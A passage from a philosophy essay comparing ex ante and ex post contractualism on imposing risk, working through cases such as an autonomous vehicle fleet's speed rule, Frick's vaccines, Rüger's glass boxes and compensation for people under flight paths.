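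Scanlon can still condemn a doctor who lets a patient die to transplant the patient's organs. Doctors have a duty to treat their patients, and prospective patients could reasonably reject a principle that made an exception whenever their organs would save more people. The doctor's intention is wrong because the act he intends is wrong.

Neither case is decisive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2012 study by Matthew Liao and colleagues, who argue that people's judgments about Loop vary a great deal with how the case is presented. The dying patient wants the drug, and perhaps her consent makes the doctor's motive irrelevant, whereas civilians targeted by a terror bomber haven't consented to anything.

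In a well-known 1989 defence of double effect, Warren Quinn argued that someone who harms people as a means treats them as if they were there to serve his purposes, and that people have a claim against such treatment beyond their claim against being harmed. The terror bomber's victims have this further claim, and the tactical bomber's don't. A contractualist could accept much of this. If a person may reject a principle because of the status it gives her, she might have a stronger objection to one that lets others use her death than to one that exposes her to the same danger as a side effect. The distinction would then depend on what the principle allows people to do to her, not on what a particular bomber intended.

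The operator gains nothing from anybody's presence in the road, so her victims don't have Quinn's additional objection, but they still have the ordinary objection that her rule will kill some of them. On Scanlon's view, she can't answer that she only foresees the deaths, because that doesn't explain why they should put up with the danger. Even on the traditional doctrine, she would need a good weighty enough to justify the deaths. If she cited the 6 million hours, a contractualist would ask her to justify the rule to each resident separately. In the variation where some residents never use the fleet, she would have to explain to them why they should run a 1 in 100,000 risk of death every year so that other people can get home 36 minutes sooner.

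## How strong a victim's complaint is: the whole loss or the loss times its probability

If a resident may object to losing her life under the fast rule, her complaint is 100,000 times as strong as it would be if she could object only to the risk of losing it.

In ex post contractualism (Latin for "from afterwards"), the strength of a victim's complaint is her whole loss, however unlikely she was to be harmed. In ex ante contractualism ("from beforehand"), the strength of each person's complaint is her possible loss multiplied by its probability for her.

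### The whole loss

Scanlon originally held the ex post view. In a 1982 essay he imagined a principle that any self-interested person would choose if she had an equal chance of being in anyone's position. The people who do worst under it, whom he called the Losers, do extremely badly, and under another principle nobody would do nearly as badly. Scanlon thought the Losers seemed to have a reasonable complaint, even though the principle was a good bet for everyone beforehand.

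Scanlon applied the same idea to risk in *What We Owe to Each Other*. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, quotes a passage in which he bases the objection to a principle on how heavy its burdens are for whoever ends up bearing them, "without discounting them by the probability" of that happening.

The operator can apply the ex post view before anyone dies. She predicts what the town will be like after a year of the fast rule and asks who could complain. Somebody will almost certainly have died, and a victim who had 40 years left will have lost about 350,000 hours of life. Under the slow rule, no resident loses more than 6 hours a year, or 480 hours over 80 years. The ex post view therefore forbids the fast rule, and would do so even if the rule killed one person a year and saved everybody an hour a day.

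Suikkanen's *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (2019) explains the appeal of counting a victim's whole loss with a case by Sophia Reibetanz. A hundred labourers are about to till a field that contains one unexploded mine. Only you can remove it, and you will certainly catch pneumonia if you go out in the bad weather. If you stay in bed, one labourer will suffer an injury ten times as bad as your illness. On the ex ante view, each labourer has a 1% chance of that injury, so each has a complaint only a tenth as strong as yours, and you may stay in bed. Reibetanz thinks this is a mistake, because we know that one labourer will be injured, and not knowing which one is no reason to discount his injury.

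An ex ante contractualist could reply, as James (2012) suggests in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, that the mine is a case of easy rescue, in which a substantial chance of grave harm to each labourer is enough to outweigh your mild illness. But a 1 in 100,000 chance is not substantial in this sense, so this reply would not help the fleet's residents.

The main objection to the ex post view is that it forbids too much. It rules out driving, because sooner or later some careful driver will kill someone like Bob, the man walking his dog. Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2003 that it also rules out flying, since falling debris will eventually kill somebody on the ground. She wrote that avoiding every remote risk to people who don't stand to benefit would be extremely burdensome. Fried uses John Broome's phrase "moral gridlock" to describe a world in which somebody can veto almost every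 action.

Scanlon saw the problem in 1998. He said that a ban on all risky activities would be "too confining" and that people may impose some risk if they take reasonable precautions. In one of his examples, some workers building television transmission towers will probably suffer as badly as Jones, the man receiving electric shocks in the television station. The builders may still go ahead if they take adequate precautions and the workers have agreed to the risk.

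Fried replies that we can always reduce a risk further, or avoid it altogether, so the question is how much we should give up to do so. In the fleet case, the slow rule is itself a precaution, so asking whether the operator has taken reasonable precautions is just asking whether she should have chosen that rule. If we compare a premature death with the nuisance of driving slowly, it's hard to see how an ex post contractualist could call the slow rule unreasonable.

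Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, defends the ex post view but makes it less strict by applying it only to foreseeable harm. He counts a harm as foreseeable when the probability that at least one person will suffer it is close to 1. He also says that this happens when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*, which isn't quite right, because if a million people each face a 1 in a million risk, the chance that at least one is harmed is only about 63%. The fast rule passes both tests easily.

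Under this restriction, the period considered matters again. The fleet has a 2.7% chance of killing somebody on a given day, so a death isn't foreseeable today but is foreseeable this year. Scanlon's test concerns general principles, which apply in every town and for as long as people accept them. Over that many trips, even a very safe fleet is almost certain to kill somebody, so an exemption for unforeseeable harm doesn't permit much.

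### Three vaccines

Johann Frick defended the ex ante view in detail in 2015. Rüger's *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (2018) combines two of Frick's examples into one, in which a virus will kill a million children unless we produce one of three vaccines.

- **Vaccine 1** saves every child but permanently paralyses one of each child's legs.
- **Vaccine 2** gives every child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. The children's outcomes are independent of one another.
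- **Vaccine 3** leaves 999,000 children unharmed but does nothing for the other 1,000, who will die. Because of a peculiarity in their genes, we know exactly who they are.

To compare the vaccines, Rüger assigns a value of 10 to life in full health, 0 to death and, for illustration, 8 to life with a paralysed leg. Vaccine 2's expected value for each child is then 0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

| | Vaccine 1 | Vaccine 2 | Vaccine 3 |
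|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Expected value for most children | 8 | 9.99 | 10 |
| Expected value for the 1,000 children with the genetic peculiarity | 8 | 9.99 | 0 |

A child's complaint against a vaccine is how much less she gets from it than she would get from another. Between Vaccines 1 and 2, every child would lose 1.99 under Vaccine 1, so the ex ante view favours Vaccine 2. Between Vaccines 1 and 3, each of the 1,000 children would lose 8 under Vaccine 3, while the others would lose only 2 under Vaccine 1, so Vaccine 1 is better. Between Vaccines 2 and 3, each of the 1,000 would lose 9.99 under Vaccine 3, while the others would lose only 0.01 under Vaccine 2, so Vaccine 2 is much better.

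An ex post contractualist would agree about Vaccines 1 and 3, where we know everybody's fate. But she would prefer Vaccine 1 to Vaccine 2, because somebody is certain to die under Vaccine 2, and that child loses 8 while each survivor gains 2. She would probably be indifferent between Vaccines 2 and 3, since children die under both. Frick thinks this overlooks the special situation of the 1,000 children whom Vaccine 3 is certain not to protect.

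Frick's main argument for Vaccine 2 starts with one child. If Ann were the only child with the virus and we cared only about what is best for her, we would give her Vaccine 2, because escaping certain paralysis is worth a 0.1% risk of death. This holds as long as life with a paralysed leg is worth less than 9.99, so Rüger's figure of 8 hardly matters. The same is true of every other child, so Frick breaks the decision about a million children down into a million decisions like the one about Ann. Whatever happens, we can tell each child's family that we did what was best for that child given what anyone knew, which we couldn't say if we had chosen Vaccine 1.

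This argument relies on ex ante Pareto, the principle that we ought to choose an option if it has higher expected value for every person than any other option does. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but thinks contractualists should reject it.

The argument respects contractualism's ban on adding up different people's complaints, since it doesn't appeal to the 999,000 children who will probably survive. Fried also thinks the ban doesn't settle whether to consult people before or after they know which group they are in. If Jane would have agreed beforehand to a rule for saving the larger of two groups, she is still the same person when she finds herself in the smaller group and wants to withdraw. She can object on her own behalf at either time, so a contractualist needs some other argument for listening to her at one time rather than the other.

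Scanlon changed his mind in 2013, in a reply to Zofia Stemplowska, and credited an earlier draft of Frick's paper. Suikkanen counts him as an ex ante contractualist from then on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism makes the weaker claim that he and most other contractualists now hold either the ex ante view or a mixture of the ex ante and ex post views.

In one of his earlier arguments against the ex ante view, Scanlon imagines a rule that selects a tiny minority of people at random and forces them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. The rule might be a good bet for everybody beforehand, because each person would probably benefit from the research and would be very unlikely to become a subject. But it seems clearly wrong. James replies that our interest in controlling our own bodies may count against the rule in a way that expected gains can't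 outweigh. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that the size of a person's expected loss doesn't always determine the strength of her complaint.

Suikkanen proposes combining the views, so that people object after the event both to what happened to them and to the risks they had to live under.

### The fleet case in hours

For a resident with 40 years left, the calculation for the original fast rule is:

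40 years ≈ 350,000 hours

350,000 hours × 1/100,000 = 3.5 hours

Over a year, the fast rule shortens her expected life by 3.5 hours and saves her 6 hours of travel, so she gains 2.5 hours. The ex ante view therefore allows the rule. Everyone else in her position gains too, and the operator can justify the rule to each of them without mentioning the town's 6 million hours.

This calculation treats an hour in a vehicle as an hour of life lost. But passengers can read or doze, so an hour of travel is usually less bad than losing an hour of life. If an extra hour of travel is only as bad as losing 35 minutes of life, the 6 hours count as only 3.5 and the resident gains nothing from the fast rule. If it is any less bad, the ex ante view forbids the fast rule.

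The strength of a complaint also depends on whether we count one year or a whole life. Under the fast rule, a small child with 80 years ahead of her loses about 7 hours of expected life this year, more than the 6 she saves. Her yearly loss shrinks as she gets older, because she has fewer years left to lose. Over the 80 years, she loses about 280 hours and saves 480. If we add up risks within a life, as Scanlon does, she has no complaint overall.

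Whether a rule seems acceptable can depend on whether we judge it for the whole year or one trip at a time. Suppose the vehicles were a thousand times as dangerous, so that each trip had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing somebody. On one trip, each resident would lose just over a second of expected life, and the passenger would save 36 minutes. If we compare the passenger's complaint with a resident's for that trip alone, the trip seems fine. But over a year the fleet would kill about 10,000 people, and each resident would lose about 3,500 hours of expected life to save 6 hours. James similarly argues that the risk of killing somebody on a drive to the shop may be too small for the driver to consider, but not for a regulator who knows that thousands of people make such trips.

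On the known streets, the same ten deaths fall on 10,000 residents instead of a million.

| | Original fast rule, every resident | Known streets, residents there | Known streets, everybody else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk of death | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0 |
| Expected life lost in a year | 3.5 hours | 350 hours | 0 |
| Travel time saved in a year | 6 hours | 6 hours | 6 hours |
| Overall effect of the fast rule | Gain of 2.5 hours | Loss of 344 hours | Gain of 6 hours |
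| Expected deaths in the group | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A resident of the dangerous streets can object to an expected loss of 344 hours under the fast rule, while the strongest complaint against the slow rule is a loss of 6 hours. The ex ante view so now forbids the fast rule, although the expected number of deaths is the same.

The verdict can change even when the risk is less concentrated than this. The operator cannot justify the rule to the residents at risk if each loses more than 12 hours of expected life, since 6 hours cancel out their own time savings and another 6 match what everybody else would lose under the slow rule. Their loss exceeds 12 hours when their yearly risk is above about 1 in 29,000, meaning that the risk of the ten deaths is spread over fewer than about 290,000 people, less than a third of the town.

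On the ex post view, the original rule and the known-streets rule are both wrong, because somebody loses 40 years under each. The size of the losses can't explain, on this view, why concentrating the danger seems worse.

The ex ante view has the opposite fault. Suppose the operator has to run the fleet fast and can either keep all the danger on the known streets, where it kills ten people a year, or spread it across the town, where it kills 400. If she spreads it, everybody loses 140 hours of expected life. If she doesn't, residents of the known streets each lose 350 hours, so they have the strongest complaint. The ex ante view compares complaints by size alone, so it implies that she should choose the rule that kills 400 people. An ex post contractualist could say that somebody dies either way and let the number of deaths break the tie.

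Public health officials face a similar conflict between saving the greatest number of people and saving those at greatest risk. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, argues that ex ante contractualism matches our intuitions in many of these cases but might not be able to match them in all. It seems to fail in the choice between ten deaths and 400.

### People who gain nothing

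Frick's argument from the single child works when a risky policy is the best bet for everyone. It doesn't help with Jeb, the Amish farmer under the flight path. Allowing flights is a bad bet for him even beforehand, because he gets no benefit from aeroplanes and bears a small risk of being hit by debris.

Rahul Kumar, who defends the ex ante view, argues that principles should permit air travel because it offers people opportunities they have good reason to want. He thinks these principles can address Jeb's concern by requiring airlines to take due care and by giving anyone who is harmed a claim to compensation. Endörfer finds it puzzling that Kumar makes these conditions part of the justification. On the ex ante view, a passenger's loss if flying were banned outweighs Jeb's tiny risk, so flying would be permissible even if due care and compensation were both impossible. Jeb can insist on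 them only because they would improve his prospects while burdening others very little.

James requires that a policy benefit people generally beforehand and that nobody have a reasonable complaint about the risks they bear. He thinks ambulances may break ordinary traffic rules because each of us has a good chance of needing to reach a hospital quickly some day. That reason also applies to Jeb, who might need an ambulance but doesn't expect to need an aeroplane. The second condition allows Jeb to object, but it doesn't settle whether his objection succeeds.

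Scanlon considers what people in a given position generally have reason to want, so one might dismiss Jeb as an eccentric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Jeb's way of life is considered and reasonable, so ignoring it would hardly treat him with respect. It suggests looking at broader principles that cover all risky activities. Jeb benefits from living where people, including him, can pursue their own goals even when this puts others at slight risk. This is a better answer, although Jeb could reply that his way of life imposes much less risk on other people than theirs imposes on him.

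In the fleet case, residents who never use the vehicles are in Jeb's position. The fast rule shortens each resident's expected life by 3.5 hours and saves them no time, while it saves each rider 6 hours. Simply comparing 3.5 with 6 still favours the fast rule.

But riders face the risk too. If the operator switched to the slow rule, a rider would lose 6 hours of time and gain 3.5 hours of expected life, a net loss of 2.5 hours. A non-rider loses 3.5 hours of expected life under the fast rule, so on the more careful comparison the non-rider has the stronger complaint.

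Now suppose the operator makes the vehicles perfectly safe for riders, even when they are crossing the road, and leaves the risk to non-riders unchanged. A rider's loss under the slow rule rises to the full 6 hours, so comparing losses favours the fast rule again. The non-riders are now the only people in danger, which surely makes their objection stronger, but the comparison makes it weaker relative to the riders'.

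So the non-riders' objection can't rest only on how much they stand to lose. It more plausibly rests on the unfairness of sharing a danger they never chose while other people get all the benefit. Contractualists can count this unfairness as an objection in its own right, as they do when a principle assigns burdens by race. But unfairness can't be measured in hours, so it is unclear how to weigh it against the riders' 6 hours.

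### Paying the victims

Kumar's answer to Jeb included compensation. Endörfer argues that an ex ante contractualist can't justify the kind of compensation Jeb should get. In his version of the case, Jeb loses his left arm to the debris, not his life. Ten million people live under flight paths without benefiting from air travel, and each has a 1 in a million chance of such an injury, so about ten will be hurt. We can compare two schemes, assuming that $500,000 would fully make up for the injury.

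- Pay $500,000 to each person who is injured and nothing to anybody else.
- Pay 50 cents in advance to everybody at risk and nothing more to those who are injured.

Paying everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and paying each injured person $500,000 both have an expected cost of $5 million. They are also worth the same beforehand to each person at risk, because a 1 in a million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents on average. An ex ante contractualist therefore has no reason to prefer paying the injured, and if the advance payment rose to $1, she would have to prefer the advance payment. Endörfer's callousness objection is that when Jeb loses his arm, we could then tell him that he has already had his dollar.

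One reply is that we would have a duty to help Jeb anyway. Endörfer says this creates a dilemma. If the duty requires help worth as much as $500,000, it would remove Jeb's complaint on the ex post view too. Both views would then permit flying, and ex ante contractualism would lose its main advantage, which is that it forbids less. If the duty requires only emergency care, Jeb ends up far worse off than he needs to be.

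Another reply is that people would worry about getting hurt without compensation, or that they dislike gambles and would rather have the insurance. Endörfer answers that we could raise the advance payment until it made up for the worry or the dislike. Someone might say this would cost too much, and he responds that each contributor's share would still be small, but that isn't always true. One of the figures he mentions, $10,000 for each person at risk, would cost $100 billion, or about $330 each if 300 million people paid. But his argument doesn't need such a large payment, because most people would probably give up a 1 in a million chance of $500,000 for a few dollars.

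I think the objection is good. Insurance is worth more to most people than its average payout, because money matters more to someone who has just lost an arm and perhaps her livelihood. An ex ante contractualist can therefore explain why paying the injured is better than paying everybody 50 cents, but not why a slightly larger payment in advance wouldn't be better still.

Compensation makes the ex post view less strict. If the airline can fully make up for Jeb's injury, he no longer has a complaint that outweighs the passengers', and flying is permissible. Endörfer adds that the people who would have to pay can object if the cost is too high, and that compensation doesn't make every kind of act permissible. For example, nobody may load five bullets into a six-chamber gun and fire it at someone's legs, even if they then pay enough to make up for the injury.

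The ex post view would permit the injuries under the fast rule if the operator compensated people fully, but it would still forbid the deaths, because money can't make up for a death. Endörfer allows an exception when a ban would also lead to deaths. If speeding ambulances kill one person but two patients would die if ambulances drove more slowly, the losses are comparable and it can be permissible to prevent the larger number of deaths. Nobody dies under the slow rule, so this exception doesn't justify the fast rule.

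Endörfer accepts that perhaps we should not set speed limits that are almost certain to kill somebody. He doesn't think a moral theory is wrong just because it demands a great deal. His position is hard to object to in the fleet case, where each resident loses 6 hours a year under the slow rule, but it would be much harder to accept if the only safe speed were zero.

An ex ante contractualist would let the operator pay the non-riders in advance. If each values an hour at $20, $70 a year would make up for the 3.5 hours they lose, and they would have no complaint about the size of the risk. The operator would then have met all her obligations before anyone died, and would owe the families of the dead only whatever a general duty of aid requires.

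### The charge of cost-benefit analysis

Fried argues that neither view gives contractualists what they want, because the ex post view forbids nearly everything and the ex ante view usually recommends whatever has the best total result, a standard contractualists hoped to avoid.

Under the original fast rule, a cost-benefit analyst counts 3.5 million hours of expected life lost across the town and 6 million hours of travel saved. An ex ante contractualist compares a loss of 3.5 hours with a saving of 6 for each resident. Her figures are the analyst's totals divided by the million residents, so the two methods must agree whenever everybody faces the same risks and benefits. The same ten people die under both methods, but the contractualist has a different reason for her verdict, because she can justify it to each resident. Fried grants that this difference matters.

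The verdicts can differ when some people face worse prospects than others. In Fried's example, a company would do least damage to land values by putting a toxic waste dump beside a poor town. The townspeople will bear most of the risk and get little of the benefit. Paying them doesn't fully answer their objection if they don't want the dump at any price, but giving them a veto does. Fried thinks a veto may be right in some cases, especially because the losers are often poor. But many large projects concentrate their burdens on some group, and if every such group had a veto, we would be back to gridlock. She notes that Scanlon gave up almost immediately on a similar case, in which the people under the flight path were poor, because a ban on flying would be too confining.

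She also thinks that unequal risk is the exception in cases of bodily harm, because we usually don't know whose risk differs from the average or can't act on that information. She offers no figures for this empirical claim. It may well be true of ordinary driving, but it is less likely to be true of a fleet operator with records of 10 million trips a year, who could find out which streets have the most collisions. If fewer than about 290,000 residents bore nearly all the risk, the ex ante view would forbid a rule that a cost-benefit analyst would approve.

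Fried's other worry is that contractualists treat two descriptions of the same risk as different risks. If a flu vaccine kills one recipient in a million and ten million people receive it, we can say that each person has a tiny chance of dying or that about ten people will die. She criticises James Lenman for suggesting that governments must meet a much stricter standard than individual drivers because small risks imposed on a large population are certain to harm somebody. She says it would make no sense to conclude that each of us may drive at 40 miles an hour but the government should limit us all to 25. An ex ante contractualist can avoid this by setting one speed limit for every driver, based on each resident's prospects over the year.

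James replies to the general charge by arguing that ex ante contractualism differs from the utilitarianism of the economist John Harsanyi. Harsanyi asked what a rational person would choose if she had an equal chance of being anyone. In the known-streets case, she might turn out to live on any street, so her chance of dying would again be 1 in 100,000 and she would accept the rule. The actual residents can reject it because they know where they live.

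But this difference depends on what the residents know. If the software picked the dangerous district by secret draw, an ex ante contractualist would have to accept the rule, just as Harsanyi's chooser does. Frick faces the same difficulty in Rüger's variants of the vaccine case, where nobody can tell which children are doomed.

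## When the rule meets a particular person

Kamm describes two ambulance policies. One lets ambulances speed, and the other also forbids them to brake for a pedestrian in plain view. Each saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills, so a resident who doesn't know whether she will one day be a patient or a pedestrian is five times as likely to be saved by either policy as killed by it. Both policies are therefore good for everybody beforehand, and an ex ante contractualist who looked only at the policies would have to approve of both. Cities do let ambulances speed, but a rule against braking seems monstrous.

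### Justifying every stage

Frick can explain the difference with his decomposition test, which concerns activities that people carry out in stages. As Suikkanen states it, a principle for such an activity is acceptable only if the voluntary actions at every stage are justifiable to each person at that time. Frick uses the test against rules like the lottery for forced medical experiments, which is a good bet for everyone until the draw. After the draw, researchers have to experiment on a particular woman against her will, and they can't justify that to her by citing the good odds she had beforehand.

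The speeding policy passes the test. The driver puts every pedestrian on his route at slight risk, and he brakes as soon as he sees one in his way. He may still kill somebody through a moment's carelessness. James remarks in *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* that only the carelessness would then be unjustified, because the driver can justify having created the danger. Under the rule against braking, the driver later sees a woman in the road and keeps going. Her risk is no longer slight, and he has to justify his action to her given the danger she is now in.

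But the five patients are also about to die. If we compare losses person by person, the pedestrian and each patient have equally strong complaints, and Scanlon's argument about strangers who need rescue would favour the five. So the decomposition test identifies the moment that needs justifying, but it doesn't settle whether driving on is wrong. To show that it is, a contractualist must also claim that a person has a stronger objection to somebody running her over than to somebody failing to get her to hospital. This is plausible, but very close to the constraint against killing that act-focused deontologists start from.

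The fleet vehicle that has detected a pedestrian is an easier case. When the engineer chose the fast rule, she could justify it to the pedestrian as a good bet, and when the trip began, the rule added almost nothing to the pedestrian's chance of dying. Now the pedestrian is in the vehicle's path. If the vehicle keeps its speed, she will lose about 40 years of life, or 21 million minutes. If it brakes, the passenger will lose perhaps one minute. The earlier justifications no longer help, so the fast rule needs an exception for anyone the vehicle detects.

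On Scanlon's theory, nobody has to work out how dangerous a particular trip is. But a contractualist who adopts the decomposition test has to look at the particular trip whenever something happens on it that changes a person's prospects. She doesn't become an act-focused deontologist, because she still has to justify the rule too, and a rule can be wrong even when each trip under it seems fine on its own.

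Automation makes it harder to say what counts as a stage. The test applies to voluntary actions, and an ambulance driver who keeps going performs one. If the ambulance drives itself and its software contains the rule against braking, the last voluntary action took place months earlier, when an engineer installed the software and every resident still had good odds. Read literally, the test would permit the rule in a self-driving ambulance and could forbid it in one with a driver. The pedestrian has no reason to accept that difference. It seems better to treat the operator as acting in each execution, since she could change the software on any day and chooses to let the ambulances run. (The fleet's engineer can't use this loophole anyway. Each resident is as likely to be the pedestrian as the passenger, and a rule that gives up 21 million minutes to save one is a terrible bet from the start.)

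### Lost records and opaque boxes

The driver can see the pedestrian, while the engineer couldn't see anybody. It isn't obvious why that should matter so much, and Rüger uses a variation on the three vaccines to argue that it shouldn't. Like Vaccine 3, his Vaccine 3* fails 1,000 children because of their genes, but nobody knows which children. The doctors tested all one million children and found exactly 1,000 carriers, but their system broke down before they could match the results to the children.

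As far as anyone knows, each child has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a carrier. The expected value of Vaccine 3* for each child is therefore 9.99, the same as for Vaccine 2 and higher than the 8 for Vaccine 1. So an ex ante contractualist has to forbid Vaccine 3 and permit Vaccine 3*, even though under each vaccine 1,000 children are certain from the start to die, and for the same reason.

Rüger adds Vaccine 3**, which would fail a different thousand children, also unknown. We have no reason to prefer either vaccine, so we pick Vaccine 3* at random. Before anyone receives it, the technicians repair the database and learn which children it will fail. Rüger thinks we clearly shouldn't switch to Vaccine 3**, because that would be a second lottery that arbitrarily favoured one thousand children over another. On the ex ante view, we should switch, since the thousand identified children now face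 certain death and Vaccine 3** gives every child good odds. If the technicians then recovered the records for Vaccine 3** too, the reason for switching would disappear. It is hard to believe that repairing a database could change what we owe the children in this way.

In Rüger's other case, a villain puts 26 hostages in glass boxes, and you must choose between two options. Twenty-five boxes have extra-heavy glass. The last has ordinary glass, and you can see that a woman called Zeta is in it.

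- The villain fires at the last box. Zeta dies and nobody else is hurt.
- The villain fires at the other 25 boxes. The heavy glass stops the bullets, but the debris permanently disfigures all 25 people, leaving each at 9.5 on a scale where 10 is full health and 0 is death.

If you refuse, he kills everyone. Contractualists would save Zeta, because nobody else's complaint is close to hers. Now make the boxes opaque, so that neither you nor the hostages know who is in the last one. Each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being there, and the expected values for each are:

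Fire at the 25 boxes: 1/26 × 10 + 25/26 × 9.5 ≈ 9.52

Fire at the last box: 1/26 × 0 + 25/26 × 10 ≈ 9.62

The ex ante view now requires you to let the villain kill the person in the last box. The result also depends on the number of hostages, although that number doesn't change what this person loses or how badly anyone else is disfigured. With 21 hostages the two options are equal, and with 20 or fewer you should save the person in the last box. Rüger concludes that the view brings back the aggregation that contractualists wanted to avoid.

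Frick calls this feature of his theory "counting the numbers without aggregating". Adding hostages changes each person's odds, so nobody has to add up different people's losses. This describes the arithmetic accurately, but it doesn't explain why somebody should die because the boxes were painted. Jeff McMahan and Tom Sinclair suggested to Rüger that the chances aren't really 1 in 26, since somebody is already in the last box and it is not in that person's interest for the villain to fire at it. Rüger answers that Frick can't say this, because it is equally true that particular children are already carriers under Vaccine 3*.

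### The doomed and the unlucky

But an ex ante contractualist who is willing to change the theory can say it. Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, defends a version on which it matters whether the victim's fate is already fixed, not whether anybody knows who the victim is. He uses a series of cases from Michael Otsuka. A comet is bringing a pathogen that will kill millions of people. The government can stop it either in a way that will cause Bob Johnson, a Floridian, to lose a leg, or by releasing a dust cloud over California that will kill exactly one of the state's 40 million residents, who has a genetic predisposition that nobody can trace.

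On Frick's view, each Californian can complain only of a 1 in 40 million risk, which is trivial next to the loss of Bob's leg. Steuwer replies that "the Californian with the genetic predisposition" already refers to one particular person, for whom the dust means certain death, so Bob should lose his leg. In the next case, the government's alternative is to spin a giant roulette wheel that will kill one Californian genuinely at random. Before the wheel spins, no particular Californian is certain to die. Each has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and Steuwer thinks the government may spin the wheel.

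Steuwer thinks doomed victims, who never had a chance of escaping the harm, have a stronger complaint than luckless victims, who did have a chance. He draws on Broome's remark that people who lose out when a scarce good is distributed have a complaint, and a stronger one if they could never have received it.

To show that names are irrelevant, he imagines the president apologising to Charlotte Williams of Santa Barbara, who is about to die from the dust, or to "the Californian with the genetic predisposition", whoever that is. Each speech is meant for one person, and adding her birthday and address doesn't improve the justification. Contractualists care whether an action could be justified to someone, and they already set aside many practical obstacles to that person hearing the justification. An operator can likewise refer to "the person 40 metres ahead" and owe that person a justification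 without knowing anything else about her.

This helps with the secret draw, which ex ante contractualists must accept if they go by what people know. On Steuwer's view, "the residents of the district that the software picked" refers to 10,000 particular people as soon as the draw is over. Each of them can object just as the residents of the known streets can, even if nobody ever opens the file.

Steuwer's example of this kind comes from a Second World War story that Anatol Rapoport told but couldn't vouch for. Bomber crews at a Pacific base had a one in four chance of surviving their missions. Under a plan that the base rejected, half the crews would have flown one-way missions, carrying extra bombs instead of fuel for the return, and the other half would have been safe. Everyone's chance of survival would have doubled. Steuwer adds that the pilots board without knowing which planes are which,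 so each still thinks he has an even chance. He believes the plan is just as objectionable, because when the planes take off, some of the men in them are certain to die. By the decomposition test, the commanders have to justify the order to those men at that point.

If the commanders follow this verdict, 75 of every 100 pilots die instead of 50, and people who would rather have been on the base that adopted the plan may not share Steuwer's reaction. Nir Eyal has suggested that the plan repels us because the commanders would be killing their own men. Steuwer thinks his reaction would be the same if saboteurs had emptied the tanks and the commanders only had to decide whether to call the planes back.

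Steuwer's distinction faces a more general difficulty, because it requires real chance in the world and not only ignorance. Frick thinks the difference between chance and ignorance has no moral importance, and Rüger doubts that physical chances exist at all. The verdict on the original fast rule, under which ten people die, would also depend on physics. If chance determines who steps off the kerb and when, the ten are luckless, and Steuwer can discount their complaints. If everything that happens in the town follows from how things already are, ten particular residents were doomed when the engineer chose the rule, and each can object to losing her whole life.

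Steuwer accepts a modest version of this. He thinks that whether we may give people a vaccine can depend on whether its rare fatal reactions come from a random mutation or from a gene, and that we often have some idea which is more likely. Operators, too, often have some idea whether a risk is random or falls on particular people. If the vehicles' software fails to recognise one model of wheelchair, the people who use that model are much more like carriers of the gene than like victims of a random mutation, whether or not the operator has noticed.

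Suikkanen counts both the harm people suffer and the risk they lived under, so he can distinguish the doomed from the luckless without relying on physics in this way. If someone plays Russian roulette on Smith and the gun doesn't fire, Smith can complain about the risk. If it does fire, he can complain about both the risk and his death. The doomed children and the luckless children suffer the same harm, but the doomed ones were at much greater risk, so their combined complaint is stronger.

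Suikkanen puts no figures on these complaints, but simple ones show how the view works. Suppose a harm counts at face value and a risk counts as the expected loss multiplied by a weight *w*. On Rüger's scale, a child who dies under Vaccine 2 loses 10 after having faced an expected loss of 0.01. A child under Vaccine 1 is certain to lose 2, so the expected and actual losses are both 2.

Vaccine 2: 10 + 0.01*w*

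Vaccine 1: 2 + 2*w*

Once *w* is a little over 4, the complaint against Vaccine 1 is stronger, so we should choose Vaccine 2, as most people think we should. In the fleet case, the victim of the fast rule had an expected loss of 3.5 hours and actually loses 350,000, while under the slow rule everyone loses 6 hours for certain.

Fast rule: 350,000 + 3.5*w*

Slow rule: 6 + 6*w*

Here the fast rule is acceptable only if *w* is at least about 140,000. A contractualist who chose a weight of 10 could therefore permit the risky vaccine and forbid the fast rule, which neither of the simpler views allows. This is attractive if one thinks that escaping paralysis is worth a small risk of death and that getting home sooner is not. However, the view gives no way to set the weight. Suikkanen says that some version of it will match whatever the right principles turn out to be. If so, it gives an operator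 little guidance until she knows which principles are right.

### One person in view against many out of sight

Frick has an argument for giving priority to identified people. A miner, Jones, is trapped and will die without an expensive rescue. With the same money, the mine could cut the risk of a fatal accident for its 100 other workers from 3% to 1%, which would save two of them on average. If the choice were between saving Jones and cutting the same risk for one worker, Bob, everyone would save Jones. Each of the 100 has the same complaint as Bob, and contractualists don't add complaints together, so we should still save Jones.

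Rüger objects that this argument favours Jones because his complaint is stronger than anyone else's, not because we know who he is. The argument therefore can't explain the glass boxes case, where every hostage has the same prospects. He also points out that two deaths is an average. The chance that at least two workers would die is about 60%, and a sensible ex post contractualist would account for that instead of treating two deaths as certain.

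With 1,000 other workers, saving Jones would lead to 20 deaths on average. Frick admits that his theory goes too far here and that anyone applying it should also consider an action's effects on people's well-being in general. Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, gives more extreme cases. In one, a genuinely random lottery will select 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to die, and we can save either them or one Californian, Ted. Each New Yorker faces a 1 in 10,000 risk and Ted faces certain death, so the ex ante view favours saving Ted. In another, a lottery will kill one trillion of a quintillion people in the Andromeda galaxy. Each of them faces a one in a million risk, and on the same reasoning we should let the trillion die to save Ted's left hand.

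Francis doesn't think Frick can fix this by adding a principle about well-being. Such a principle would have to let 800 deaths outweigh one without letting any number of headaches outweigh a death. But it would then already determine how to weigh small risks against large ones, so we would no longer need the ex ante view. An operator could easily have to choose between spending her budget on treatment for one dying passenger and spending it on brakes that will save ten residents next year. Under the ex ante view, she should treat the passenger.

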